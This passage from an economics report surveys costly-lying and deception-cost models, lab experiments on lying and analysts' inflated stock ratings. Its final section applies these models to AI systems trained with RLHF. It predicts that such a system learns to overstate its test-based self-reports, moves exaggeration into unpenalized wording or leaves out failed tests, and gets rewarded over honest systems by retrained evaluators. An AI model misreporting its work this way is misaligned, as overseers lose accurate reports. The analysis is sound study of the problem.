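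The gains in the table are modest, but they can be much larger if the speakers with the worst news are also the keenest to exaggerate. Frankel and Kartik suggest this is plausible for online sellers, since those who buy fake reviews may also skimp on quality. In an extreme case, the equilibrium is almost as bad as ignoring the reviews, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

Commitment is difficult because it requires the listener to keep ignoring useful information. Once analysts have written their reports expecting investors to use a weight of 0.59, the investors would do better with 0.74. The listener also has to be important enough for speakers to notice the policy. If a large search engine gives less weight to features that website owners can easily manipulate, the owners will manipulate them less. One bank among many can't change how borrowers manage their credit scores, so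 underusing the scores only puts it at a disadvantage.

The result also depends on what the listener wants to know. A college may care about a student's skill at preparing for a test because it could help in later courses. If the college puts enough weight on this skill relative to the student's underlying ability, it should respond *more* strongly to test scores than it would in equilibrium. With s = 1 and the two traits unrelated and equally variable, this happens when the weight on test preparation exceeds about 38%.

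Frankel and Kartik study only linear rules, in which each extra point in the claim has the same effect on the listener's response. In slides for a 2020 talk on the paper, they say that nonlinear rules can typically do better. A version of the under-reaction result also holds in a simple model of theirs, in which all speakers respond to incentives in the same way but claims have an upper limit.

### An imprecise standard

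In the examples so far, an honest claim was the true state. But a regulator often has to judge a claim against rules that describe the state imperfectly. Suppose accounting rules require a company to value its land at the price it originally paid. Under those rules, a share worth $20 might be valued at $18 or $23. If the rules give $23, an analyst who writes "$20" breaks them, and could comply only by writing "$23", which would mislead investors.

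In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) study a speaker who faces both a lying cost, for departing from the rules, and a *deception cost*, for moving the listener's belief away from the truth. US securities law has penalties of both kinds. The Securities and Exchange Commission can penalize a company for a material misstatement without showing that investors relied on it, whereas the damages a court awards typically depend on the loss the misstatement caused.

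If the analyst knows the share's true value, her payoff in their model is

estimate − (c/2)(claim − t − x)² − (e/2)(estimate − t)²

The rules prescribe a claim of t + x, which differs from the truth, t, by the *language noise*, x. The analyst knows x, but investors don't. The lying cost has intensity c, and the deception cost has intensity e. As in Sobel's definitions, lying depends on the words, and deception depends on the belief they produce.

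With this payoff, the analyst would most like the estimate to be 1/e dollars above the true value. The analysts in earlier sections wanted the estimate to be only b dollars too high, so they effectively already had a deception cost.

Suppose x is $1, so that the rules prescribe a claim that is $1 too high. If the analyst follows them, she avoids the lying cost, but investors overestimate the share because they don't know x. If she leaves x out, the estimate is more accurate, but she has broken the rules. Her best choice is a compromise. If w is again the weight that investors give claims, a dollar of language noise moves her claim by

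c/(c + we)

times as much as a dollar of true value does. When e is zero, this ratio is 1, and all the noise goes into the claim. A higher c raises the ratio towards 1 whenever e is positive.

On top of this compromise, the analyst adds the same amount to every claim. If the rules are right on average (x averages zero), this exaggeration is w/c. A higher lying cost reduces the exaggeration, but that doesn't help rational investors, who would have subtracted it anyway. The higher cost also makes claims follow the rules more closely, including the rules' errors, which investors can't subtract.

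A higher deception cost instead increases exaggeration. The analyst filters out more of the language noise, so investors give her claims more weight. Each extra dollar she claims then raises their estimate by more, which leads her to exaggerate more. The deception cost doesn't discourage this, because investors can predict the exaggeration and so aren't deceived.

The table shows the results of these formulas when the true value and the language noise both have a variance of 1. The analyst's loss is the average lying cost plus the average deception cost.

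| Lying cost, c | Deception cost, e | Average exaggeration | Investors' remaining variance | Analyst's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.86 |

With e = 1, reducing c from 4 to 0.1 lets investors learn nearly all of what the analyst knows, instead of little more than half. But the claims look far less honest, because the average exaggeration rises from 13 cents to $9.10. Someone who chose the penalty that kept claims closest to the truth on average would therefore choose the wrong one for rational investors, though credulous investors would be much better off with that heavier penalty.

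As c approaches zero with e fixed at a positive value, investors learn everything the analyst knows, and her loss grows without limit. When c is exactly zero, the corresponding equilibrium gives investors no information. This resembles the earlier result that a tiny penalty leads to full revelation. Bertomeu and Cheynel likewise warn against taking the limit literally, because a speaker who faced such losses would probably refuse to communicate if she could.

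### Choosing the two penalties

What investors learn in this model depends only on the ratio of e to c. Penalties of c = 1 and e = 10 therefore give them the same information as c = 0.1 and e = 1, but the analyst's loss is about a fifth as large.

Bertomeu and Cheynel find that the penalties that reveal nearly everything at the lowest cost to the speaker combine a very high deception cost with a moderate lying cost. If the analyst knows the true value exactly, c should approach 1 divided by the standard deviation of the language noise, and her loss then approaches that standard deviation. In the example both numbers are 1, and if the noise doubled, c should halve. So the less precise the rules are, the less strictly a regulator should enforce them.

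The speaker's loss can shrink further if the penalty falls mainly on claims that are both false under the rules and misleading. Bertomeu and Cheynel add a term proportional to the product of the two errors, (claim − t − x)(estimate − t), and show that the speaker's expected loss can then approach zero while the listener learns almost everything. But when an inflated claim leaves the estimate too low, this term is negative and reduces the penalty, which in some cases could even become a payment to the speaker. They therefore don't propose it as a literal system of fines.

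All of these results concern *linear equilibria*, in which the claim is a linear function of the true value and the language noise, and the listener's estimate is a linear function of the claim. Bertomeu and Cheynel leave open whether other equilibria are more efficient, but one of their comparisons shows that some can be. If there is no lying cost, a speaker with a heavy deception cost can communicate through intervals, as in cheap talk, and the intervals become very fine as e grows. In the example, the analyst's loss then approaches 0.89, compared with 1 in the best linear equilibrium. The linear equilibrium has a lower loss only if the standard deviation of the true value is more than about 1.13 times that of the language noise. When the rules are very imprecise, it may therefore be better not to penalize departures from them.

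The advice to tolerate some lying also depends on where the noise comes from. If the rules are exact but analysts have different motives, a higher lying cost makes claims more informative, because analysts then differ less in how much they exaggerate. In the earlier example with s = 1, doubling the lying cost reduces investors' remaining variance from 0.32 to 0.15. Bertomeu and Cheynel find a similar effect when they extend their model to speakers with private motives. A regulator who wants to inform rational investors therefore has to know whether analysts' motives or the rules themselves are the main source of noise, because stricter enforcement reduces the noise from motives but can increase the noise from imprecise rules.

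### Private reference points

The standard that makes lying costly can be private. In *Private Languages*, Bertomeu (2026) gives the example of an analyst who has to justify a price target with her firm's own valuation model. Departing from the model's result is costly to her, but investors never see that result. Other speakers might be held to an auditor's internal checklist or an institution's own standard. These private standards may track the truth closely, loosely or not at all.

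When all variables are normally distributed and losses are quadratic, this gives the same trade-off. The speaker wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount, which is equivalent to having a deception cost. A higher cost of departing from the reference point passes on more of that point's noise. With a bias of 1 and a reference point equal to the truth plus noise, the equations are the same as Bertomeu and Cheynel's for e = 1.

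When claims have an upper limit, Kartik finds an equilibrium in which no professor makes a claim in a range just below the top. If professors have different private reference points, those with equally good students write different letters, and Bertomeu shows that their claims leave no such gap, though some professors may still pool at the highest claim. The gap disappears partly because Bertomeu considers equilibria in which the employer's offer rises continuously with the claim. In Kartik's equilibrium, the offer jumps at the top.

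Bertomeu also calculates the speaker's cost of near-full revelation when the true state is bounded but claims are not. As the intensity of the reporting cost approaches zero, the average cost approaches a finite number that doesn't depend on how noisy the reference points are. For recommendation letters with equally likely ranks and squared losses, that number is b. This agrees with the earlier model without noise, where the lying cost in state t approached 2bt, which averages to b because the average rank is one half. The proof assumes that employers' responses converge to their responses without noise as the intensity vanishes, which is a large part of what needs to be proved. The bell-curve version has an exact solution and doesn't need this assumption.

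A reference point that has nothing to do with the state can still help a speaker communicate. Suppose each professor has a habitual way of describing students, regardless of the students' ability. If professors with better students gain more from a higher offer, they depart further from their usual description, and employers can learn something from the reports even without knowing what each professor usually writes. But this result looks fragile, because in the bell-curve version a linear equilibrium can convey information only if the intensity of the reporting cost multiplied by the variance of the reference points exactly equals the variance of the state.

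### When only deception is costly

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, remove the lying cost. They argue that an untruth is costly only if it changes what someone believes. A patient who leaves the dentist and says she just had the best time of her life has told a lie, but no reasonable person believes it.

Their deception cost also differs from Bertomeu and Cheynel's. They compare the listener's belief with the belief the listener would have had if the speaker had sent the message the equilibrium prescribes, rather than with the truth. Nobody deceives in equilibrium, because if speakers gained by departing from the prescribed messages, listeners wouldn't trust those messages. The possibility of deception still limits what speakers can communicate.

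We can adapt their example to a university department with 90 students, of whom 30 are good. Employers hire a student if the student is at least 50% likely to be good, and the department wants every student hired. If deception is free, employers ignore the department's descriptions and hire nobody.

Now suppose that the department gains 1 for each student hired, and that the deception cost equals the change in the employer's probability that the student is good. If employers expect honest descriptions, the department gains 1 from calling a weak student "good" but incurs a deception cost of 1. It has no reason to lie, so honesty is an equilibrium and employers hire the 30 good students.

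If deception is prohibitively costly, the department can do even better, because it can commit to a grading policy, as the department does in Min and Ederer's model. It describes 30 weak students as "good" along with the 30 good ones, and employers hire all of them. The department deceives nobody in Eilat and Neeman's sense, because it follows the policy that employers expect.

The department is thus better off when deception costs it more, and Eilat and Neeman prove that this always holds when the speaker's preferences don't depend on the state. Employers are best off in the middle case, where they make no mistakes. When deception is free, they fail to hire 30 good students, and when it is prohibitively costly, they hire 30 weak ones.

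Eilat and Neeman also add the deception cost to the standard cheap-talk example, in which the speaker wants an action only b above the truth. The deception cost has the same effect there as a smaller bias, so the speaker can communicate more. But Kartik's pattern of separation below a cutoff and pooling above it can't occur. A professor with a better student has a lower lying cost for the same claim, whereas the deception cost of passing off a student at 0.20 as one at 0.30 is the same as that of passing off a student at 0.80 as one at 0.90. If professors can separate in one part of the scale, they can therefore separate everywhere.

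The words themselves have no literal meaning in Eilat and Neeman's model, so, like cheap talk, it can't explain why recommendation letters are flattering.

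## Do people exaggerate in the way the models predict?

Experiments clearly show that many people give up money to avoid lying. There is weaker evidence that their aversion to lying grows smoothly with the size of the lie. In the experiment closest to Kartik's model, speakers exaggerate and listeners discount what they hear much as he predicts, but people who think only a step or two ahead would produce a similar pattern.

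### Giving up money to tell the truth

Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, paired students anonymously. The speaker in each pair knew how much two options, A and B, would pay them both. A was always better for the listener and B for the speaker. The speaker told the listener in a message that one of the options, either A or B, would earn the listener more. The listener, who knew nothing else about the payments, then chose an option. Most listeners followed the message, and most speakers expected them to, so a lie would usually get the speaker the better payment.

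Other students chose between the same pairs of payments without sending a message. This shows how many people want option B when they don't have to lie for it.

| Speaker's gain from B | Listener's loss from B | Speakers who lied | Students who chose B directly | First share divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 40% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 58% |

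In every row, fewer people lied to get option B than chose it directly. People also lied less often when the lie did more harm and more often when it paid better, which Gneezy took as a sign that they weigh a lie's consequences.

*Would I lie to you?* (Hurkens and Kartik, 2008) offers a simpler reading. Suppose some people never lie, and everyone else lies whenever they prefer the outcome that the lie produces. The harm to the listener then affects how many people want option B, but not how many of those are willing to lie for it. The last column estimates that willingness, which stays near one half and is almost the same when the gain and the loss are both $10 as when they are both $1. Neither Gneezy's data nor Hurkens and Kartik's own experiments could reject this two-type hypothesis. This does not confirm it, because the lower figure in the second row might reflect a real difference that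 a larger sample would detect.

Gneezy's speakers could tell only one lie, so his experiment can't show whether they would have minded a bigger misstatement more. Most studies of that question use a task without a listener. Subjects roll a die in private, report the result and receive more money for a higher number. Nobody can identify an individual liar, but the experimenter knows how often each number should come up.

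*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experimental studies of this general kind. On a scale where 0 is the average under complete honesty and 1 means everyone reports the best-paid outcome, the overall average was 0.234. If a die paid its face value in dollars, the average report would be about 4.1, compared with 3.5 for honest subjects and 6 for those who cared only about money. People therefore gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes made little difference.

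### Does a bigger lie cost more?

An average of 0.234 could mean that a quarter of people lie as much as they can, or that nearly everyone lies a little. Each pattern corresponds to a different form of the lying cost.

Suppose people draw a number from 1 to 10 and receive $1 for each unit they report. If lying costs them k(report − truth)² dollars, overstating by one unit costs k, the second unit adds 3k, and the third adds 5k. Someone with a k above 1 tells the truth, and someone with a k between 1/3 and 1 overstates by exactly one. Only someone with a k below 1/15 would turn a 2 into a 10. We should therefore see many small lies, unless almost everyone has either a very high k or a very low one. If the cost of lying is flat, anyone who lies reports 10, because a bigger lie pays more and costs nothing extra.

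Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) ran an experiment of this kind in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*. The most common lie was to report the highest number, which is what a flat cost predicts. Some subjects lied only partially, such as by reporting an 8 or a 9, and at first sight their cost of lying seems to rise with the size of the lie.

Two variations of the experiment suggest another motive. The experimenter could check which number a subject had drawn in some sessions but not in others, and partial lies were more common when the experimenter couldn't check. Subjects also told more partial lies when the highest number was less likely to come up. Neither change affects how far a report of 8 is from the number drawn, so a cost of lying that depends only on this distance can't explain the results.

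A wish to look honest can explain why some people lie but stop short of the maximum when nobody can see the true number. A report of 10 arouses suspicion because so many liars choose it, and more so if true 10s are rare. Someone who reports an 8 instead gives up $2 to look more honest. If the experimenter knows the true number, reporting an 8 doesn't hide the lie, so liars have less reason to hold back. Abeler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from new experiments designed to distinguish between possible explanations. They found that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

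The desire to look honest is hard to fit into the costly-lying model. Kartik's lying cost, C(m, t), depends on the claim and the truth, whereas the cost of looking dishonest depends on what the audience infers from the claim. That second cost can be high even when the claim is true, so an honest subject who draws a 10 may hesitate to report it.

Some evidence favors a cost that rises with the size of the lie. In *The aversion to lying*, Lundquist and colleagues (2009) studied people who could lie to another person about private information before a deal, and found that they were more averse to bigger lies. Across the kinds of message compared, subjects lied least when they could write in their own words. This matters for applying laboratory results to recommendation letters, because letter writers use their own words, while most experiments let subjects choose only from a fixed list of messages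 or numbers.

Judging from these studies, people probably differ in how much they mind lying. Some mind so much that they rarely lie, others hardly mind at all, and a smaller group limits the size of its lies, partly to appear honest. Such a population would still exaggerate on average, but listeners could no longer correct for this by subtracting the same amount from every claim, because an honest speaker and an exaggerator may make the same claim.

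### Exaggeration and discounting in the laboratory

Testing the equilibrium predictions requires a listener who can respond and a speaker whose bias the experimenter controls. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had subjects play versions of the cheap-talk game. Speakers revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But there was also what economists call *overcommunication*: at every level of conflict, speakers' messages were more informative than in the most informative cheap-talk equilibrium, and listeners relied on them more than they should have.

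In *Money talks?*, De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) fitted Kartik's model to such a game. The true state was a number from 0 to 10, with every number equally likely, and the speaker could claim any number in that range. The listener then chose an action and lost points equal to the square of the distance between the action and the state. The speaker wanted the action to be 1, 2 or 4 higher than the state, depending on the session. Dividing these numbers by ten gives the recommendation-letter example, with biases of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40.

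Each of the three main treatments had 60 subjects, who played 45 rounds with changing partners and could look up the recent claims, actions and true states in their group. Subjects were not fined for lying, so any lying cost had to come from the speakers themselves.

Speakers used the numbers with their ordinary meaning but inflated them, more so when the bias was larger. Near the top of the scale, claims tended to pool at 10. Listeners subtracted more from the claims when the bias was larger. The next table compares the correlation between listeners' actions and the true state in the last 20 rounds with two predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that listeners learned the state exactly.

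| Bias | Best cheap-talk equilibrium | Lying-cost equilibrium with k = 0.25 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Communication was better than cheap talk allows, but with a bias of 2 or 4 it was worse than in this version of the lying-cost model. Listeners subtracted close to the correct amount. For claims above 9, in the baseline group for de Haan and colleagues' regressions, speakers overstated the state by 1.56 points when the bias was 1, and listeners subtracted 1.54. With a bias of 2, the figures were 2.64 and 2.58. With a bias of 4, speakers overstated by 4.82 and listeners subtracted only 4.22, so listeners were still slightly too trusting.

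De Haan and colleagues also let speakers burn money by giving up points where the listener could see it. In theory, this could reveal every state even without lying costs, but the speaker would have to burn 2b more points for each extra unit of the state, where b is the bias. Speakers preferred to use words, and even those with states above 7.5, who had little room left to exaggerate, burned nothing in 69% of cases when the bias was 1 and in 58% when it was 4.

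When speakers did burn points, they usually burned far fewer than full revelation requires. But with a bias of 1, each point burned went with about half a point less exaggeration among high claims, and listeners reduced their discount by about the same amount. So speakers who ran out of higher claims could stand out by burning points instead, which the model with lying costs alone doesn't allow.

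### How well does the fitted cost hold up?

For each treatment, De Haan and colleagues estimated the value of k that best fit the claims and the value that best fit the listeners' actions. If k measured a stable dislike of lying, all six estimates would be about the same.

| Bias | k estimated from claims | k estimated from actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

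De Haan and colleagues find that k differs across the three treatments by more than chance would explain. They suggest that people find it harder to lie to someone whose interests are closer to their own, such as a friend or relative.

The cost may instead rise less steeply than the square of the lie. Suppose the true cost is proportional to the lie, at p per point. At a lie of x points, a quadratic cost kx² has the same marginal cost if k = p/(2x), so the fitted k falls as lies get bigger. Since a larger bias leads to bigger lies, the estimates of k would fall across treatments as the bias increases, even if people's dislike of lying never changed. The data in the tables don't distinguish between these explanations.

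The estimates for a bias of 4 are also less informative than they look. Kartik's equilibrium can convey information only if the bias, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below k + 1/4. With k = 0.15, that limit is 0.40, which equals the bias in this treatment. The fitted model therefore predicts that practically every speaker will claim 10, as it would with any smaller k, but real speakers revealed a little more than that. The lying-cost and cheap-talk equilibria fit the listeners' actions in this treatment about equally well. The lying-cost equilibrium has slightly smaller squared errors, but the cheap-talk one has a slightly better likelihood. With a bias of 1 or 2, the lying-cost equilibrium fits clearly better on both measures.

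The implied cost of lying is tiny. With k = 0.23, overstating the state by 3 points costs the speaker about 2 points, or roughly 2.5 euro cents. Yet many of Gneezy's speakers turned down $10 rather than send one false message.

This gap may arise because subjects who have played dozens of rounds come to regard exaggeration as normal. An inflated number is still a lie by Sobel's definition, but speakers may feel little guilt if they know that listeners will correct for the inflation. Whatever the reason, an estimate of k from one setting is a poor predictor of k in another.

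### Lying aversion or limited reasoning?

A rival theory, the *level-k* model, explains exaggeration without any lying cost. (Here k counts steps of reasoning, not the intensity of the lying cost.) The simplest speaker tells the truth, and the simplest listener believes it. Each further step of reasoning is one more round of the escalation described earlier for free lies, in which speakers add b, then 2b, and so on. Most people stop after a few steps, so their claims are inflated but still informative, which is the overcommunication that Cai and Wang observed. They analyzed their data with a model of this type and with one in which people choose imperfectly but make costlier mistakes less often.

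Costly-lying models and limited-reasoning models both predict that exaggeration increases with the speaker's bias, that listeners discount what they hear, and that claims cluster at the top of the scale. De Haan and colleagues compared only equilibrium models, so although Kartik's costly-lying model did well in their experiment, the result doesn't show that it would outperform a limited-reasoning model.

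The private die-roll tasks offer the clearest evidence that lying aversion exists. Subjects can see that reporting a higher number earns them more, and they don't have to predict how a listener will react. Limited reasoning about other people therefore can't explain why subjects leave most of the available money unclaimed.

Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2007) found a link between honesty and moral disapproval of lying. In *An Experimental Study of Truth-Telling in a Sender-Receiver Game*, subjects who had received a false message could pay to punish the liar. Those who punished told the truth more often than a model of self-interested but error-prone players predicts, while those who didn't behaved much as the model predicts. Confusion alone would not easily explain why the excess honesty was concentrated among people willing to pay to punish liars.

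Other evidence favors limited reasoning. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (*Pinocchio's Pupil*, 2010) tracked speakers' eyes as they studied the payoffs. The payoffs they looked at matched what the level-k model predicts, which suggests that many weren't working through the listener's side of the problem. Speakers' pupils also dilated more when they told bigger lies. This could reflect guilt that grows with the lie, or the mental effort of working out how far to mislead someone, since effort dilates pupils too.

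The theories also differ on how practice should affect exaggeration. A lying cost should stop it from growing once speakers and listeners have adjusted to each other, whereas people who merely hadn't thought far enough ahead should exaggerate more as they learn. In *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming* (2016), where two speakers addressed the same listener, Minozzi and Woon found that exaggeration increased over time and communication deteriorated, which they attribute to step-by-step reasoning and learning. De Haan and colleagues also saw somewhat more inflation in later rounds, but the correlation between claims and true states barely fell with a bias of 1 and didn't fall significantly with the larger biases either. Their subjects may have been approaching a stable level of exaggeration, or learning slowly.

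Some behavior fits either account. In the experiment by Burdea and colleagues, senders sometimes admitted that the state was one in which the receiver should reject them. They may have disliked lying, or they may not have considered what they could achieve by lying.

A more decisive test would look at speakers in the lowest state. They tell the truth in the lying-cost equilibrium that Kartik studies, while a level-k speaker who has taken one or two steps of reasoning adds b or 2b even there. Experimenters could also charge speakers a known fine of k(claim − state)², with k well above their own lying cost, and see whether exaggeration falls as the formula predicts. The experiments described here mostly vary the bias, the stakes or what others can observe, and infer the lying cost from behavior.

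The present evidence suggests that aversion to lying and limited reasoning both affect how people communicate. Aversion to lying explains why so many people are honest when they have nobody to outwit, and limited reasoning helps explain how speakers and listeners behave when they do.

### Stock recommendations and the people who follow them

Security analysts usually rate shares as "strong buy", "buy", "hold", "sell" or "strong sell", and they rarely use the last two. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied how investors on the New York Stock Exchange responded to these ratings. They used trade-by-trade records to measure whether buying or selling pressure was stronger after a recommendation. They analyzed large trades, made mostly by institutions, separately from small ones, made mostly by individuals.

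| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | buy | buy |
| Buy | no reaction | buy |
| Hold | sell | no reaction |

Small traders took analysts' stock ratings literally. Large traders read "buy" as "hold" and "hold" as "sell", as listeners should if analysts inflate their ratings by about one step. They discounted ratings even more when the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares, which gave the analyst a stronger reason to inflate the rating. The market thus seems to contain both the rational and the credulous listeners that the theory describes.

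But trading records don't show what investors believed. Malmendier and Shanthikumar consider whether small investors don't find it worthwhile to learn about analysts' incentives. This could well explain why an individual doesn't know which bank underwrote which company. It is a less convincing explanation for taking "hold" at face value, because anyone who looks at a handful of ratings can see that analysts almost never say "sell".

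Inflated ratings might also reflect sincere optimism, since banks may assign analysts to companies the analysts like. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar test this by comparing analysts' recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. But small investors follow recommendations, while forecasts matter more to institutions, so an analyst who wants to attract small investors has less reason to inflate the forecasts.

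"Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?" found that many analysts combined overly positive recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, and that this was more common where analysts had stronger incentives to mislead. This pattern is hard to explain as sincere optimism, and it shows that speakers can choose where to exaggerate. The company's next earnings report will confirm or contradict a forecast, but no later event shows as plainly that a "buy" should have been a "hold". If being proved wrong is part of the lying cost, the analysts exaggerate where that cost is lower and readers are more credulous.

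## What do the models predict for an AI trained under an imperfect penalty?

An AI system that reports on its own work is in much the same position as an analyst who rates a client's shares. Costly-lying models predict that the system will learn to overstate its results by a regular amount if developers reward it for making a good impression and penalize only the misstatements they catch. The overstatement grows if the evaluator learns to discount it.

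Suppose an AI system writes a program and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 10, how well the program meets the customer's requirements. The true state, t, is the score supported by the system's own evidence, such as its test results. An evaluator reads the report and estimates the program's quality, and this estimate sets the system's reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's answers, and developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Developers then train the system to give answers that score well with the reward model, or with another language model acting as judge.

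The bias, b, comes from the reward for a better impression. If an estimate of 8 earns more than an estimate of 7 for the same program, the system gains by exaggerating. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that RLHF creates such a bias because it rewards fluent, polite answers over true ones. This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how large b is.

The intensity of the lying cost, k, is the weight of the penalty multiplied by the chance that developers catch a misstatement. For example, if developers catch 10% of misstatements and deduct 2.5 times the square of each one they catch, k is 0.25. Kartik interprets k similarly for stock analysts, whose lying cost is higher the more their pay depends on accurate assessments.

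With squared losses, the system's average reward then has the same form as the analyst's payoff in the earlier examples. Training makes highly rewarded reports more common, which can lead to the same claims as deliberate planning would, even if the system never works out which reports earn the most reward.

### Fixed and retrained evaluators

The calculations below apply the squared-loss example to AI training. They are original to this report, not published results, and they ignore the ends of the scale until we discuss crowding at the top.

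If an evaluator believes every claim and never changes, the system's best exaggeration is b/(1 + k), as it was for an analyst whose investors believed everything. With b = 1 and k = 0.25, that is 0.8.

Now suppose the developers compare reports with the programs' actual quality, find that claims run 0.8 too high, and retrain the evaluator to subtract 0.8. They then train the system again. If the evaluator subtracts d and the system exaggerates by x, the system loses (x − d − b)² because the estimate differs from its ideal, and kx² because of the penalty. The total is smallest at

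x = (b + d)/(1 + k)

The system now exaggerates by 1.44. The table continues the process, with the evaluator always subtracting the exaggeration from the previous round.

| Round | Evaluator subtracts | System exaggerates by | Evaluator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 2.36 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 3.57 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 4 | 4 | 0 |

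The limit is b/k, the same exaggeration that analysts with valuable shares approach in equilibrium. Each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap.

Developers who looked only at the evaluator's accuracy would see steady improvement, while the reports became less and less accurate. The system's total loss also rises, from 0.2 in the first round towards 5, mostly because of penalties.

Retraining seems to make evaluators harder to exploit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied alternating between training a system and retraining its reward model. Overoptimization means training so hard against a reward model that higher scores no longer reflect better answers. In simulations that used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of the truth, overoptimization shrank with each retraining, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The evaluator's error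 in the table also falls fastest at first, but it eventually disappears. The comparison is loose, because a system can exploit a reward model in many ways besides overstatement.

Bertomeu and Cheynel prove that a similar process converges in their model, where the listener can change both the weight given to claims and the amount subtracted. In the earlier example where both of their penalties were 1, a listener who starts out believing every claim moves from a weight of 1 to 0.80, 0.70 and then 0.65 under their formula. A listener who starts out ignoring claims moves from 0 to 0.50, 0.58 and then 0.60. Both approach 0.62, so in their model the final weight doesn't depend on the evaluator's initial trust.

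The chance of detection affects the destination. The next table keeps the penalty at 2.5 times the square of the misstatement.

| Chance of detection | k | Exaggeration in round 1 | In round 3 | In round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.41 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.95 | 3.57 | 4 |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.89 | 2.38 | 5.54 | 8 |

Halving the chance of detection doubles the final exaggeration. But lowering that chance from 10% to 5% raises exaggeration by only 11% in the first round and 22% in the third, so a short experiment could miss most of the effect.

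The exaggeration builds up slowly because, with squared losses, an extra point in the estimate is worth less as the estimate approaches the system's ideal. If every extra point were worth 2, however high the estimate, the system would exaggerate by 4 from the first round. Subtracting a constant from its claims wouldn't change that, because another point would still be worth 2. Exaggeration that doesn't grow over the rounds is therefore compatible with the b/k formula.

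### Five predictions and how they could fail

To test the predictions, experimenters need tasks where they know both how good the work is and what evidence the system had about it.

Overstatement should appear at nearly every level of quality. Suppose that b = 1, k = 0.25 and programs are equally likely to deserve any score from 0 to 10. In Kartik's equilibrium, the system claims 3.2 for a program worth 1, 6.1 for one worth 3, and 9.6 for one worth 6. Only the very worst and very best programs get accurate reports. Mostly honest reports with a few enormous lies would count against the model, even if the average overstatement were the same, and so would errors that were as often too low as too high. Accurate reports at every level would count against it only if tiny misstatements carried almost no penalty, because a penalty that rises steeply from the start can make honesty the best choice.

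Claims should also crowd at the top rating. If a fixed evaluator believes every claim, the system claims 10 for every program worth more than 9.2, which is 8% of them. In Kartik's equilibrium, where the evaluator discounts claims, the cutoff falls to about 6.2 and 38% of programs get a 10. Claims that bunched at 8, with few above it, would be evidence against the model, because the system could gain by claiming slightly more. Such bunching might mean that training had rewarded the appearance of modesty, much as some people in the number-reporting experiments stopped short of the maximum to look honest.

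Better detection should reduce exaggeration. With a retrained evaluator and enough room on the scale, doubling the chance of detection should eventually halve it. If exaggeration stayed the same after long training at both levels of detection, the penalty for lying would not be what limits it. Testing this requires changing the actual checks during training, because telling a trained system that checks are more frequent only tests whether it responds to information about penalties.

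If the penalty covers only some kinds of statement, exaggeration should move to the others. Kartik notes that his model allows a speaker to combine a claim that carries a penalty for lying with words that carry none, as when a firm reports its earnings and adds an explanation of them. An AI system might likewise report a program's score accurately but call the program "robust" or leave out a failed test.

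Suppose a credulous evaluator adds the impression from the score to the impression from the wording, and developers penalize exaggeration in each separately. With b = 1 and a penalty intensity of 0.25 for each, the system exaggerates by 0.44 points in the score and 0.44 in the wording. If developers raise the intensity for the score to 1, exaggeration falls to 0.17 in the score but rises to 0.67 in the wording, so the total only falls from 0.89 to 0.83. If developers penalize only the score, the score becomes accurate and the wording misleads the evaluator by a full point.

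An accurate score is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Experimenters could test for this shift by varying the penalty on scores and measuring the impression that whole reports make on readers who haven't seen the program. The prediction fails if the wording stays the same while the scores become more accurate.

Finally, a retrained evaluator should mark down honest systems. Once it has learned to subtract 4, it will turn a truthful report of 7 into an estimate of 3. Experimenters could check this by giving the evaluator accurate reports on programs of known quality. If it rated them correctly, it might be able to judge the program directly or recognize an honest author, and the system would then have less reason to exaggerate. A fixed evaluator that takes claims at face value shouldn't mark down honest systems, so if it did so before any retraining, that would need another explanation.

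Such an evaluator could also mislead developers who use it to choose between systems. For equally good programs, it would rate the honest system 4 points below the one that had learned to exaggerate.

### Does learning lead to equilibrium?

The b/k formula describes a stable outcome, which training may never reach. Simulations of simple learning algorithms in cheap-talk games give mixed results.

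Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had one algorithm learn to send messages while another learned to respond to them. The main version had six possible states, six messages and eleven actions. Each algorithm learned only from its own rewards, starting with a lot of random experimentation that gradually died away. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations for each level of bias.

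The two algorithms mostly converged to an equilibrium, more reliably when they experimented longer. Converging took between about 200,000 and 3.2 million interactions. As the bias increased, the messages carried less information. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the algorithms reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Above 0.3, this version of the game has no informative equilibrium.

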